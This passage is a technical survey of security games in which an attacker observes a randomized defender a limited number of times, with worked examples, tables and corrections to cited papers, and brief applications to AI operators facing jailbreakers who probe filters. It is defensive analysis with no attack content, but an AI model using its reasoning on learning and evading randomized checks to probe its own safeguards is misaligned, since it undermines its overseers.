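With two observations, the attacker chooses target 3 when the guard has appeared once at each of the first two targets. Each of those then looks worth 1.3 × 3/5, or 0.78, while target 3 looks worth 4/5, or 0.80. The defender's best mix guards target 3 about 16% of the time and each of the others about 42%. With three observations, the guard can't have appeared equally often at targets 1 and 2 unless it also appeared at target 3, so one of the first two always looks better than target 3. The defender can then leave target 3 unguarded and guard each of the others half the time.

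The attacker's extra observation therefore raises the defender's payoff from about −0.784 to −0.65. The Stackelberg value is about −0.788. But a defender who plans for three observations gets only −0.825 against an attacker who made two, because that attacker attacks the unguarded target 3 half the time.

An and colleagues call a target safe if no possible set of counts would lead the attacker to choose it. They prove that the defender never needs to guard a safe target, provided it can leave guards idle. Suppose the defender withdraws the guard whenever the draw would send it to a safe target. The attacker's comparison among the other targets depends only on how often the guard appeared at each of them, so the attacker makes the same choice as before, and the chosen target has the same coverage. A guard at a safe target therefore has no value as a decoy. The defender can also leave safe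 targets out of the calculation, which roughly halves the solver's work.

Sometimes the defender should leave a target unguarded even though the attacker might choose it. In another of their examples, three targets are worth just under 4/3 each, a fourth is worth 1, and the attacker makes nine observations. (An and colleagues print the higher value as 1.334, but under their own rule it must be below 4/3, such as 1.333.) The attacker chooses target 4 only after seeing the guard exactly three times at each of the others. If the defender guards those three equally and never guards target 4, this happens about 8.5% of the time. Guarding target 4 would reduce the loss in those cases, but it would take the guard away from the targets the attacker chooses the other 91.5% of the time.

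Leaving target 4 unguarded gives the defender a payoff of about −0.898, compared with a Stackelberg value of about −0.923. The Stackelberg mix would guard target 4 about 8% of the time. An attacker who learned that the defender's mix left target 4 unguarded would attack it, and the defender would get −1. Like the last plan, this one depends on how accurately the defender estimates how long the attacker watches.

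### Tests on random games and airport data

To see how much a defender could gain in less contrived games, An and colleagues generated 100 random games, each with five targets and one guard, and averaged the results. They drew each player's reward at each target from 0 to 100 and each penalty from −100 to 0. They drew the defender's payoffs separately from the attacker's, so the games were not zero-sum.

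The mix planned for the right number of observations always beat the Stackelberg mix, whether the attacker's prior was even over the targets, followed the solution of a zero-sum version of the game, or was halfway between the two. The advantage was smaller with the better-informed zero-sum prior. The defender's payoff tended to fall as the number of observations rose, so the ups and downs in payoff in the small games seem to average out over many larger games.

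In a separate test on zero-sum games with four targets and few observations, the planned mix protected the most valuable target more than the Stackelberg mix did, and protected those next in value less. An attacker who starts from an even prior thinks the most valuable target is no better guarded than the rest, and so tends to attack it. As the number of observations rose, the planned mix moved towards the Stackelberg mix.

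Another test simulated attackers using real payoffs from the system that schedules dog patrols at Los Angeles airport. The defender had one dog team for the airport's eight terminals. The planned mix again gave the defender a significantly higher payoff.

The strong prior described earlier probably explains much of the defender's gain in these tests. Suppose target A gives the attacker 90 if unguarded and −50 if guarded, target B gives 75 or −50, and the other three are clearly worse. The attacker starts with an alpha of 10 for each of the five configurations. If the guard never leaves A, an attacker who has seen it there five times still expects about 52.7 from A and 52.1 from B, and attacks A. After six observations, the estimates are about 51.0 and 52.5, and the attacker switches to the unguarded B.

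A permanent guard at A would therefore stop every attacker who makes up to five observations and none who makes six. A real attacker who saw the guard at A all five times would probably infer, without a sixth observation, that it stays there. The gains in these tests depend on the attacker learning as slowly as the model assumes.

### When the estimate is wrong

An and colleagues also measured how much the defender loses when the attacker makes a different number of observations than the defender planned for. The table gives the average loss compared with planning for the right number. The last column is for the Stackelberg mix.

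| Actual observations | Planned for 1 | Planned for 3 | Planned for 5 | Planned for 7 | Planned for 10 | Planned for full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.9 | 11.6 | 15.1 | 21.3 | 49.3 |
| 3 | 11.8 | 0 | 4.9 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 42.3 |
| 5 | 23.4 | 13.1 | 0 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 35.9 |
| 7 | 28.9 | 19.2 | 7.3 | 0 | 4.8 | 32.4 |
| 10 | 41.0 | 32.6 | 21.7 | 14.5 | 0 | 26.2 |

The defender loses less by overestimating the number of observations than by underestimating it by the same amount. The defender loses 8.2 by planning for ten observations when the attacker makes five, and 21.7 by planning for five when the attacker makes ten. In the full results, overestimating leads to the smaller loss for every pair of numbers from 1 to 10.

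The example with targets A and B suggests why. A defender who expects few observations can keep the guard at A nearly all the time. If the attacker watches longer than expected, they notice this and attack B, which is almost unguarded. A defender who expects many observations has to send the guard to B more often. If the attacker then watches for less time than expected, they still attack A, and the defender only misses some chances to catch them.

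A defender who plans with a poor estimate of the number of observations usually does better than one who plans for an attacker with full knowledge. Against an attacker who makes ten observations, the defender loses 21.7 by planning for five, 26.2 by planning for full knowledge, and 32.6 by planning for three. In the full results, using an estimate does worse than planning for full knowledge only when the attacker makes at least eight observations and the defender has planned for three or fewer.

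### Why planning for full knowledge does badly in these games

Losses of 26 to 49 are large on a scale from −100 to 100, especially compared with the two-target game, where planning for full knowledge loses at most 0.028 once the attacker has made at least one observation. The main difference is that the random games are not zero-sum. So, as Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014) point out in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, the experiments don't contradict their proof that planning for full knowledge is nearly optimal in zero-sum games when the attacker makes a reasonable number of observations.

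In a game that isn't zero-sum, the Stackelberg mix often relies on an indifferent attacker choosing the target that is better for the defender, but an attacker who has seen only a sample of draws will rarely be exactly indifferent. In the game used earlier to explain RECON, the even Stackelberg mix gives the defender an average of 5 if the attacker chooses target 1 and −5 if the attacker chooses target 2. If the attacker goes wherever the guard appeared less often, each target is equally likely to be chosen after any odd number of observations, however large, so the defender's average payoff is 0.

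*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) proves a general version of this result for defenders with two actions. If the Stackelberg strategy mixes both actions, and the defender's payoff jumps when the attacker's belief moves slightly to one side, then the defender's expected payoff stays below the Stackelberg value for any finite number of observations.

Their remedy is to move the mix slightly away from the point of indifference, so that the attacker prefers the target the defender wants attacked. In the same game, if the defender guards target 1 with probability 0.4 and target 2 with probability 0.6, an attacker who makes 11 observations chooses target 1 about 75% of the time, and the defender's average payoff is about 2.0 instead of 0. The more observations the attacker makes, the smaller the move can be, because the attacker's estimate is less likely to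 fall on the wrong side of the indifference point.

Muthukumar and Sahai tested this with an attacker who has no prior and trusts the raw frequencies. Their random games had five targets and one guard, and were almost the same as those of An and colleagues except for the scale of the payoffs. The Stackelberg mix was still very fragile on average, and the adjusted mix did much better even with very large numbers of observations. So the strong prior, which slows the attacker's learning, is not the only reason the Stackelberg mix is weak in these games.

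The adjusted mix is also much easier to compute. The defender finds the Stackelberg mix by standard methods and then shifts it, without listing any sets of counts or needing to know the attacker's prior. However, this method doesn't exploit what the attacker fails to learn, so the defender may miss some of the gain available when the attacker makes only a few observations.

### Choosing an estimate

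In games like the random ones, the defender should decide on a plausible range for the number of observations and plan for a number above the middle of that range. If the attacker might make one to ten observations, planning for seven has the smallest worst-case loss, 15.1. If all ten numbers are equally likely, planning for eight has the smallest average loss, about 7.0. Planning for full knowledge loses 49.3 at worst and 36.1 on average over the same range.

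These figures come from simulations in which the defender is wrong only about how long the attackers watched. The attackers otherwise follow the assumed model exactly. They start with the prior that the defender expects, apply the Dirichlet update, and choose the best target given their belief. An attacker who learns faster than the model assumes is like one who has made more observations, which is another reason for the defender to assume a high number. The test also stops at ten observations. If the attacker could have watched for months, a defender in a game that isn't zero-sum should use a slightly shifted Stackelberg mix.

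In a zero-sum game with a single attack, the defender should depart from the Stackelberg mix only with good evidence about both the number of observations and the attacker's prior. An AI operator can count the queries from one account, but several accounts may belong to the same person, and users can share what they learn. In either case the count is only a minimum, and an operator who relies on it will assume too few observations, which does more harm than assuming too many.

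## Estimating how long an attacker watches when watching costs something

A defender who plans for a fixed number of observations has to guess that number. If each observation takes the attacker time or money, or risks arrest, the defender can try to calculate the number instead, because a sensible attacker stops watching when another observation isn't worth it. *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* (An, Brown and colleagues, 2013) builds a model on this idea.

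### When to stop watching

As in the fixed-number model, the attacker has a Dirichlet prior and sees one whole configuration per observation. After each observation, the attacker either attacks the target that looks best or makes another observation at a cost of λ.

Let *o* stand for the counts so far, *n* for the number of observations, and *U*(*o*) for the expected payoff of the attack that now looks best. Attacking immediately is worth *U*(*o*) − λ*n*, because the attacker has already paid for *n* observations. The value of the attacker's position, *V*(*o*), is the better of attacking now and looking again:

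*V*(*o*) = max{ *U*(*o*) − λ*n*, Σ Pr(*A* | *o*) × *V*(*o* + *A*) }

The sum runs over all configurations. Pr(*A* | *o*) is the attacker's estimate of the chance of seeing configuration *A* next, and *o* + *A* is the counts after seeing it. The formula doesn't include the defender's true mix, so the defender can again work out the attacker's plan before choosing a mix.

In the game with one guard and two targets worth 1 and 0.99, with a uniform prior and a cost of 0.1 per observation, an immediate attack is worth 0.5. After one observation, the best attack is worth 0.66 or 0.667, depending on where the guard was. Observing once and then attacking is therefore worth about 0.563 after the cost, so the attacker observes. A second observation would add less than 0.002 to the value of the attack, which is less than its cost, so the attacker stops after one.

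At a cost of 0.023, the attacker watches for longer. A second look is still not worth its cost by itself, but it is worth taking because it may make a third look useful. If the second look shows the guard at the other target, the attacker is back to an even guess worth 0.5, and a third look would raise that to 0.597.

| Cost of one observation | What the attacker does | Defender's best probability of guarding target 1 | Defender's payoff |
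|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.164 | Attacks target 1 immediately | 1 | 0 |
| 0.03 to 0.16 | Looks once | 0.502 | −0.4975 |
| 0.023 | Looks twice, and a third time if the first two differ | 0.502 | −0.4975 |

The attacker in the last row often looks only twice, but always chooses the same target as someone who makes three observations, because a third look can't change the majority when the first two agree. A defender who noticed the attacker often looking twice and used the best mix for two observations would get only about −0.532.

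### A limit on the number of observations

An and colleagues prove that the attacker must eventually stop watching. The attacker's estimate of a target's coverage is a fraction whose denominator, *D*, is the sum of the alphas plus the number of configurations plus the number of observations. If the next observation shows the target unguarded, the denominator rises by 1 and the numerator stays the same, so the estimate falls by at most 1/(*D* + 1).

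Let *M* be the largest difference, at any target, between the attacker's payoff for success and for failure. One more observation can then raise the value of the best attack by at most *M*/(*D* + 1). This amount shrinks with every observation, while the cost stays at λ. Once it is below λ, neither the next observation nor any later one can pay for itself. The attacker therefore attacks immediately if

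*n* > *M*/λ − (sum of the alphas) − (number of configurations) − 1.

Suppose *M* is 15, there are five configurations and every alpha is 0. At a cost of 0.4, the right-hand side is 37.5 − 0 − 5 − 1 = 31.5, so the defender need not consider more than 32 observations. At a cost of 0.2, the right-hand side is 69 and the limit is 70. If every alpha were 10, the right-hand side at a cost of 0.4 would be negative, and the attacker would attack without observing.

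In An and colleagues' formula, this limit, *M*/λ, doubles when the cost halves, although they describe its growth as exponential. The number of possible sets of counts grows much faster. With five configurations, it rises from about 436,000 for up to 32 observations to about 17 million for up to 70.

When each observation costs little, the limit is far above the number of observations an attacker would normally make. Suppose two targets are each worth 1, the prior is uniform, and the attacker must choose an odd number of observations, *n*, in advance. The attack is then worth 3/4 − 1/(4(*n* + 2)) on average, so most of the benefit comes from the first few observations. If each observation costs 0.0001, the attacker does best with 47 or 49, while the limit is 9,998. In this game, quadrupling the cost of each observation only roughly halves the number the attacker makes. An AI operator who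 raises the cost of queries, for instance by closing accounts, shouldn't expect a proportional fall in probing.

### Calculating both sides' plans

The simplest way to find the attacker's plan is to start at the limit, where the attacker must attack, and use the formula for *V* to work backwards to the first decision. An and colleagues tested this method with five configurations and found that it became too slow at costs below 0.4.

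Their faster method, forward search, begins with a short horizon, such as one observation, and calculates a low and a high estimate of the value of the attacker's starting position. The low estimate assumes that the attacker must attack at the horizon. The high estimate assumes that the attacker gets the game's largest reward there, minus the cost of the observations. If the estimates are equal, looking beyond the horizon can't change the plan, and the search ends. If they differ, the program doubles the horizon and recalculates both. The method could handle a cost of 0.3 but was much slower at 0.2.

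An approximate version calculates only the low estimate and stops when a longer horizon hardly changes it. It was much faster, and at the strictest setting it found plans that were just as good for the attacker in the random games. It was also the only method that could handle 20 or more configurations, and the example with judge models has 20 possible committees. But it can stop too soon. In the two-target game with a cost of 0.023, extending the horizon from one observation to two doesn't change the estimate, because the second observation is useful only if a third can follow. The approximate version would therefore stop there, with the incorrect result that the attacker observes only once.

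Once the defender knows the attacker's plan, the rest of the calculation follows the fixed-number method, except that the defender lists only the counts at which the attacker attacks. These counts can come from different numbers of observations.

Because the number of observations varies, the formula that An and colleagues print for the probability of each set of counts is wrong. At a cost of 0.023, the attacker may finish after seeing the guard twice at target 1 and once at target 2. These counts can occur in three orders, but in one of them the guard is at target 1 in the first two observations, and the attacker would have attacked before making a third. The printed formula includes all three orders. With an even mix, its probabilities for the whole game add up to 1.25 instead of 1. A defender who uses this method should count only the orders in which the attacker is still watching at the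 last observation.

### Tests with known and misjudged costs

An and colleagues tested the defender's plan on 20 random games with five targets and one guard. Rewards were between 0 and 10, penalties were between −10 and 0, and every alpha was 0. The attacker always followed the stopping rule. At every observation cost from 0.2 to 0.6, the defender did best with the plan based on that rule, second best by assuming the attacker made a fixed number of observations, and worst by assuming the attacker fully knew the defender's strategy. The advantage over the fixed-number plan shrank when the attacker had a stronger prior.

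This is weak evidence about real attackers, since the simulated ones behaved exactly as the winning plan assumes. The fixed-number plans may also have been poor. When An and colleagues varied the number, they tried only five to twelve, although they note that the attacker watches very little when the cost is high. They also report solving the defender's problem as printed, and if their program counts the impossible orders too, some of the payoffs are wrong.

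They also tested a defender who overestimates the cost by a random amount of up to 0.1 or 0.2. The error made little difference when the true cost was high, because the attacker hardly watched. At lower costs it hurt the defender more, though the plan still beat both alternatives. They didn't test underestimates because the calculations would have taken too long. This omission may not matter much, since overestimating the cost means expecting too few observations, which was the more harmful mistake in the fixed-number tests. A bigger limitation is that the largest error tested only doubled the cost, while an operator could easily misjudge a jailbreaker's costs by a factor of ten.

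A modest error in estimating the observation cost can sharply lower the defender's payoff if it changes whether the attacker looks at all. In the two-target game, a defender who thinks an observation costs 0.2 leaves the guard at target 1 and expects a payoff of 0. If the true cost is 0.15, the attacker looks once, sees the guard and attacks target 2, and the defender gets −0.99.

### Attackers who can predict the defender

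The attacker in the stopping model learns only by watching, but an attacker who can work out the defender's mix by reasoning does not need to watch. Economists have studied this problem in games between a leader, who acts first, and a follower. The value of commitment is how much more the leader gains when the follower sees the leader's choice than when both choose at the same time.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight errors in what the follower sees can destroy this value. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example:

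| | Follower plays *S* | Follower plays *C* |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays *S* | leader 5, follower 2 | leader 3, follower 1 |
| Leader plays *C* | leader 6, follower 3 | leader 4, follower 4 |

When the follower can see the leader's choice, the leader plays *S*, the follower also plays *S*, and the leader gets 5. If they choose at the same time, the leader does better with *C* whatever the follower plays. The follower expects this and plays *C*, so the leader gets 4.

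Now suppose the follower misreads the leader's choice one time in a hundred. If the leader always plays *S*, the follower treats any apparent *C* as a misreading and still replies with *S*. The leader can then switch to *C* and get 6. A follower who understands this won't believe that the leader always plays *S*, and the only equilibrium without randomizing is for both to play *C*.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that the result depends on ruling out randomized strategies. Suppose the leader plays *S* 99% of the time and *C* otherwise. An apparent *C* is equally likely to be real or a mistake, so the follower has a reason to act on it. In equilibrium the follower answers an apparent *C* with *C* about half the time, which is enough to stop the leader from playing *C* more often. The leader gets about 4.99, almost the full value of commitment.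 Turocy finds that an equilibrium of this kind exists whenever the follower reads the leader correctly at least three quarters of the time. The equilibrium in which both play *C* remains, so the leader can't be sure of the better result. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend the reply to most games with several leaders and followers.

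Charging the follower for an accurate look can do more lasting damage to the leader's advantage. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, study rivals who spend money to win a prize. Suppose a law is worth 3 to one lobby group and 2 to another, and each group's chance of winning is its share of their total spending. If the second group can see the first group's spending for free, the first spends 1.125, the second replies with 0.375, and the first group's expected payoff is 1.125. If looking has even a tiny cost, the second group won't pay to confirm what it can already predict, so the first group has no reason to spend extra to discourage it. The groups then spend 0.72 and 0.48, as they would if they chose at the same time, and the first group's expected payoff falls to 1.08.

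Randomizing doesn't help the first group. Exactly one level of spending is best for it, whatever it believes about its rival, so it won't mix several. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) extends the result to many standard games, including competition between firms over quantities or prices. It also shows that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational. One way to model such players is quantal-response equilibrium, in which they choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. The follower then can't be certain what the leader did, so looking may be worth a small cost.

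Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that this uncertainty is normal, since few followers are completely sure of a leader's preferences, beliefs or good sense. Any doubt that could change their reply gives them a reason to look. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, shows that the all-or-nothing choice also matters. If the follower can choose how accurate a signal to get, and the cost of accuracy is low enough, the leader can randomize and keep the full value of commitment. Both objections seem strong for security, where attackers often know little about the defender and can choose how closely to watch.

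### What this means for a randomized defence

In a zero-sum game with a single attack, an optimal mix guarantees the defender the Stackelberg value whether or not the attacker watches to learn the mix, so the defender has no commitment advantage to lose if the attacker doesn't watch. In the two-target game, an attacker who reasons perfectly but sees nothing attacks target 1 about 49.75% of the time. The defender then gets the same payoff wherever the guard stands and has no reason to abandon the Stackelberg mix. A cost of watching can't hurt this defender, but it helps only against attackers who don't work out the mix for themselves.

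In other security games, a defender can do much worse by hiding its randomized strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which one guard must cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. Air marshals face a similar restriction because they have to fly complete tours.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff if guarded / unguarded | 10 / 9 | −2 / −3 | 1 / 0 |
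| Attacker's payoff if guarded / unguarded | 2 / 5 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 |

The defender wants the attacker to choose target 1. If the attacker knows the mix, the defender guards targets 1 and 2 half the time and targets 3 and 4 the other half. Targets 1 and 2 are then equally attractive to the attacker, who by the usual convention breaks the tie in the defender's favor and chooses target 1, so the defender gets 9.5. If the attacker doesn't check the mix, the defender guards targets 1 and 2 all the time, because targets 3 and 4 never attract an attack. An attacker who foresees this chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2.

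A defender in this position should make the mix easy to check, for example by publishing it and letting outsiders audit the draws. Von Stengel and Zamir prove in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004) that a leader whose mix is visible never does worse than in an equilibrium of the game where both sides choose at the same time.

If a guard who can cover a pair of targets can also cover either one alone, the Stackelberg mix is also an equilibrium strategy. The defender's payoff may still fall if the attacker sees nothing, because the attacker no longer has to break ties in the defender's favour. In another example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the defender always guards the same target whether or not the attacker can see the mix, but gets 1 when the attacker sees it and only 2/3 in one of the equilibria where the attacker doesn't.

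### Watching for a limited time at no cost

An attacker may have a deadline instead of a cost. *A Patrolling Game for Adversaries with Limited Observation Time* (Asghar and Smith, 2018) models an intruder who can watch a robot patrol for a limited time before either attacking a location or leaving. Watching has no cost, so the intruder always uses all the available time. The robot chooses each next location at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current location. An attack takes several time steps, and the robot catches the intruder if it visits the location before the attack is complete.

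The intruder also dislikes uncertainty. They estimate the payoff of each possible attack, subtract a penalty that grows with the variance of the estimate, and leave if no attack still has a positive value. The defender can therefore gain by making the patrol hard to attack, which keeps the intruder's payoff low even if they know the probabilities. Making the patrol hard to learn as well leaves the estimates so uncertain that many intruders give up.

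Asghar and Smith compared two patrols of seven locations, using 100 simulated intruders for each. The game was zero-sum, so a lower payoff for the intruder was better for the defender.

| Patrol | Intruders who left | Intruder's average payoff | Intruder's payoff with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to attack | 1% | 3.88 | 4.25 |
| Hard to learn and attack | 67% | 1.96 | 6.79 |

The patrol that was hard to learn did much better against intruders with limited time but much worse against those who knew the probabilities. On these figures, it is the better choice only if the chance that the intruder knows the probabilities is below about 43%. With ten locations, its advantage against intruders with limited time was smaller. A third of them left, compared with none for the other patrol, but the average payoff fell only from 29 to 25.

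The benefit depends heavily on how cautious the intruder is. In these simulations, the intruder's aversion to uncertainty varied at random from none to strong. An intruder with no aversion attacks whenever the estimated payoff is positive, however unreliable the estimate, so a patrol that is hard to learn is unlikely to deter them. A jailbreaker who loses little by failing may behave similarly.

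## How quickly the defender's gain from secrecy disappears

In a zero-sum game with a single attack, the most a defender can gain from secrecy falls roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so it about halves if the attacker watches four times as long. Blum and colleagues proved this with an explicit formula. The gain also shrinks in other games, but there the Stackelberg mix has a separate weakness that can lower the defender's payoff by a fixed amount, however long the attacker watches.

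### The limit in zero-sum games

Blum and colleagues assume that the attacker sees *k* whole configurations, drawn independently from one mix, and takes the raw frequencies as the truth. The defender has *m* guards, each of whom can cover up to *d* targets at once. All payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The gain from secrecy is then at most

2 × √( ln(*mdk* + 1) / *k* ) + 2 / (*mdk* + 1),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The total number of targets doesn't appear in the formula, and the number that the defender can cover at once matters only slightly:

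| Observations | Limit with one guard covering one target | Limit with ten guards covering five targets each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.53 | 2.11 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 1.58 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

No two payoffs can differ by more than 2, so a limit of 0.88 or 1.53 rules out very little. The theorem is informative about an attacker who watches hundreds of times, but not very informative for the 5 to 20 observations that simulations usually study.

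### Why the limit holds

The proof starts from the fact that, in a zero-sum game, the Stackelberg mix guarantees the defender at least the Stackelberg value, whatever the attacker believes. The limit on the gain from secrecy therefore also limits how much the defender can lose by using this mix instead of the best mix for *k* observations.

Next, treat the attacker's observations as a mix. If the attacker saw configuration A three times and B once, the observed mix is 75% A and 25% B. The defender could have used that mix, but would have received at most the Stackelberg value against an attacker who knew it. The real attacker believes the observed mix is the true one, so they choose the same target. The defender can therefore beat the Stackelberg value only if that target has more coverage than the attacker observed. With payoffs between −1 and 1, an extra ε of coverage raises the defender's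 payoff by at most 2ε.

After an attacker has made *k* observations, the chance that a target's observed frequency of coverage is more than ε below its true coverage is at most *e* to the power −2ε²*k*, by Hoeffding's inequality. For 100 observations and a shortfall of 0.1, this bound is about 14%.

The limit only has to account for the *mdk* + 1 targets from which the attacker would gain most if they were unguarded, however many others there are. Each observation shows guards at no more than *md* targets, so *k* observations show them at no more than *mdk*. At least one of the top *mdk* + 1 targets therefore looks completely unguarded, and the attacker prefers it to any lower-ranked target. This restriction matters because, with thousands of targets, some would probably look badly guarded by chance, and adding up the probabilities for all of them would give a useless limit.

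Blum and colleagues then set ε to √(ln(*mdk* + 1)/*k*). There is then at most a 1/(*mdk* + 1) chance that any of the top targets looks worse guarded than it is by more than ε. If one does, the defender gains at most 2, which gives the second term of the formula. Otherwise the defender gains at most 2ε, which gives the first term.

The proof uses *m* and *d* only through their product, the largest number of targets that one configuration can cover, so an AI operator in a zero-sum game could replace *md* with the largest number of jailbreak methods that any one configuration blocks. The defender can also use an approximate Stackelberg mix, which helps because the exact mix can be very hard to compute when each guard covers several targets. If the approximate mix guarantees a little less than the Stackelberg value, the limit on the loss rises by the same amount.

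### How close the limit is to the real gain

In small games, the real gain is often far below the limit. In the game with two targets worth 1 and 0.99, the payoffs run from −1 to 0, so the limit is half as large as in the table. For four observations it is 0.83, but the best mix gains only about 0.011. (That attacker used Bayes' rule, but one who used raw frequencies would make the same choices.)

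However, no valid limit can shrink much faster than one over the square root of *k*. Blum and colleagues show this with a game in which the defender can guard either of two equal groups of targets. At a valuable target, the defender gets 1 if the target is guarded and −1 if it isn't. At the others, it gets a tiny positive or negative amount. The Stackelberg mix guards each group half the time and gets 0.

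A defender who expects 100 observations can guard the valuable group about 55% of the time. Usually the attacker sees that this group is guarded more than half the time and attacks the other one, where the defender loses almost nothing. But about 16% of the time, the attacker happens to see the valuable group guarded no more than half the time and attacks it. The defender then gets about 0.1 on average, so the overall gain is about 0.016. For *k* observations, the gain is about 0.16/√*k*.

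At 100 observations, the theorem's upper limit is at least 0.45, which is 28 times this gain. So the proofs show how fast the largest possible gain shrinks, apart from a slowly growing logarithm, but leave its size quite uncertain.

The gain shrinks this slowly only if the defender adjusts the mix to the number of observations. A defender who always guarded the valuable group 55% of the time would lose the gain once attackers watched long enough to notice. The Stackelberg mix can also earn a little extra from attackers who misjudge it, but that extra disappears much faster.

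Muthukumar and Sahai give an example of the faster decline. In their zero-sum game, the Stackelberg strategy mixes two actions evenly. It gives the defender 0.5 against the attacker's two sensible replies and 1 against a third. Only an attacker who thinks the first action has a probability above 2/3 would choose the third. An attacker who sees one draw makes this mistake half the time, so the defender gains 0.25 on average. The gain falls exponentially with more observations, to about 0.057 with 11 and about 0.0002 with 101.

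The limit applies to the difference between two payoffs and says nothing about their ratio. In another example from Blum and colleagues, one guard protects 100 targets, and the defender gets 1 for catching an attacker and −1/99 otherwise. The Stackelberg mix covers every target 1% of the time and gets 0. If the attacker makes nine observations, the defender can spread the guard over only ten of the targets. At least one of those ten always looks unguarded and attracts the attack, so the defender gets about 0.09. The ratio between the two payoffs is infinite, although the gain is modest. (The targets have equal values, so the example relies on the attacker breaking ties in favour of the ten.)

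The theorem also depends on the attacker believing the raw frequencies. A Bayesian attacker with a strong prior can learn far more slowly. Suppose that in the game with one guard and two targets worth 1 and 0.4, the attacker starts with an alpha of 100 for each configuration. If the guard never leaves target 1, the attacker still attacks it after 151 observations, and the defender gains 0.286. The theorem would limit the gain to 0.189 after that many observations in a game on that scale. It is therefore risky to use the theorem to dismiss secrecy when attackers have firm beliefs, but it would be just as risky to count on those beliefs lasting through 151 contrary observations.

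### When the defender can cover very many targets

A defender with enough coverage can keep a large gain from secrecy while the attacker has made only a few observations. Blum and colleagues prove this with an arrangement of guards, which is easiest to follow when the attacker makes two observations.

Suppose three guards protect 300 equally valuable targets, and the defender gets 1 for catching the attacker and 0 otherwise. The Stackelberg mix covers each target 1% of the time, so the defender gets 0.01 on average. Now suppose the defender protects only six of these targets, labelled AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. The defender chooses among four configurations, A, B, C and D, with equal probability, and each configuration guards the three targets whose labels contain its letter. Each of the six targets is therefore guarded half the time.

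An attacker who sees configurations A and B has never seen a guard at CD. Any two observations leave at least one of the six targets looking unguarded. If the attacker attacks that target, the defender gets 0.5 on average instead of 0.01. In the example as printed, the attacker picks one of the six over the other 294 only because of a tie-breaking rule, but making the six slightly more valuable has the same effect.

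This gain shrinks as the attacker makes more observations. After three observations, there is a 3/8 chance that the attacker has seen each of the six targets guarded at least once and so attacks one of the others, which the defender never guards. The defender's average payoff falls to about 0.31. After ten observations it is about 0.003, which is lower than the payoff from the Stackelberg mix.

To preserve a gain of nearly half a unit for more observations, the defender needs far more coverage. For *k* observations, *md* must be at least half the number of ways to choose *k* items from 2*k*:

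| Observations | Targets that one configuration must be able to cover |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 126 |
| 10 | 92,378 |

The defender must also be free to choose which targets each configuration covers. A single AI filter may well block hundreds of known prompts, but its operator can't easily choose them to fit a pattern like this one.

### A game where longer watching doesn't help the Stackelberg mix

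Blum and colleagues also show that their theorem fails outside zero-sum games. Their example has one guard and the following payoffs, with any other targets worth 0 to both sides:

| | With a guard | Without a guard |
|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | defender 1, attacker 0 | defender 0, attacker 1 |
| Target 2 | defender 0, attacker 0 | defender −1, attacker 1 |

Apart from scale, this is nearly the same as the game used earlier to illustrate RECON. The even Stackelberg mix gives the defender 0.5 against an attacker who knows the mix. It gives the defender only 0 on average against an attacker who makes an odd number of observations, however large, and goes wherever the guard appeared less often.

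The defender can fix this by guarding one target slightly more often than the other, but the paper appears to have the two targets reversed. The authors' copy sets target 1's coverage at 0.5 + ε. The attacker would then usually see target 1 guarded more often and attack target 2, and the defender would get about −0.5. To draw the attack to target 1, the defender must guard it slightly less than half the time. Muthukumar and Sahai use essentially the same game, and their payoffs agree with this correction.

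With a coverage of 0.45 at target 1 and 101 observations, for example, the attacker chooses target 1 about 84% of the time. The defender gets 0.45 on average in those cases and −0.45 in the rest, or about 0.31 overall. The best coverage depends on the number of observations:

| Observations | Payoff with coverage 0.45 at target 1 | Payoff with coverage 0.40 | Best coverage | Payoff with best coverage |
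|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.120 | 0.203 | 0.31 | 0.254 |
| 101 | 0.309 | 0.383 | 0.40 | 0.383 |
| 1,001 | 0.449 | 0.400 | 0.46 | 0.455 |
| 10,001 | 0.450 | 0.400 | 0.485 | 0.484 |

The defender needs only a rough estimate here of how many observations the attacker makes. For any number from 11 to 1,001, a coverage of 0.40 gives the defender a payoff within about 0.06 of the best possible.

This defender also does better when the attacker learns more. With a coverage of 0.45, the defender's payoff rises from 0.12 at 11 observations to nearly 0.45 at 1,001. Muthukumar and Sahai note that both sides can benefit from making the mix easier to learn. In a game like this, a defender who has moved away from the even mix has good reason to publish the new mix.

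### How much a fragile mix loses

Muthukumar and Sahai's theorem about defenders with two actions also gives a lower bound on how much a fragile mix loses. As the number of observations grows, the loss compared with the Stackelberg value approaches at least half the sudden drop in payoff that occurs when the attacker's belief moves slightly to the wrong side. In the game above, the payoff drops by 1, from 0.5 to −0.5, and the defender loses 0.5.

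More observations don't help, because the Stackelberg mix lies on the boundary between two replies. The attacker's estimates get closer to the true mix, but about half of them still fall on the wrong side of the boundary. The problem doesn't arise if the Stackelberg strategy is a single fixed action, since the attacker sees the same action every time.

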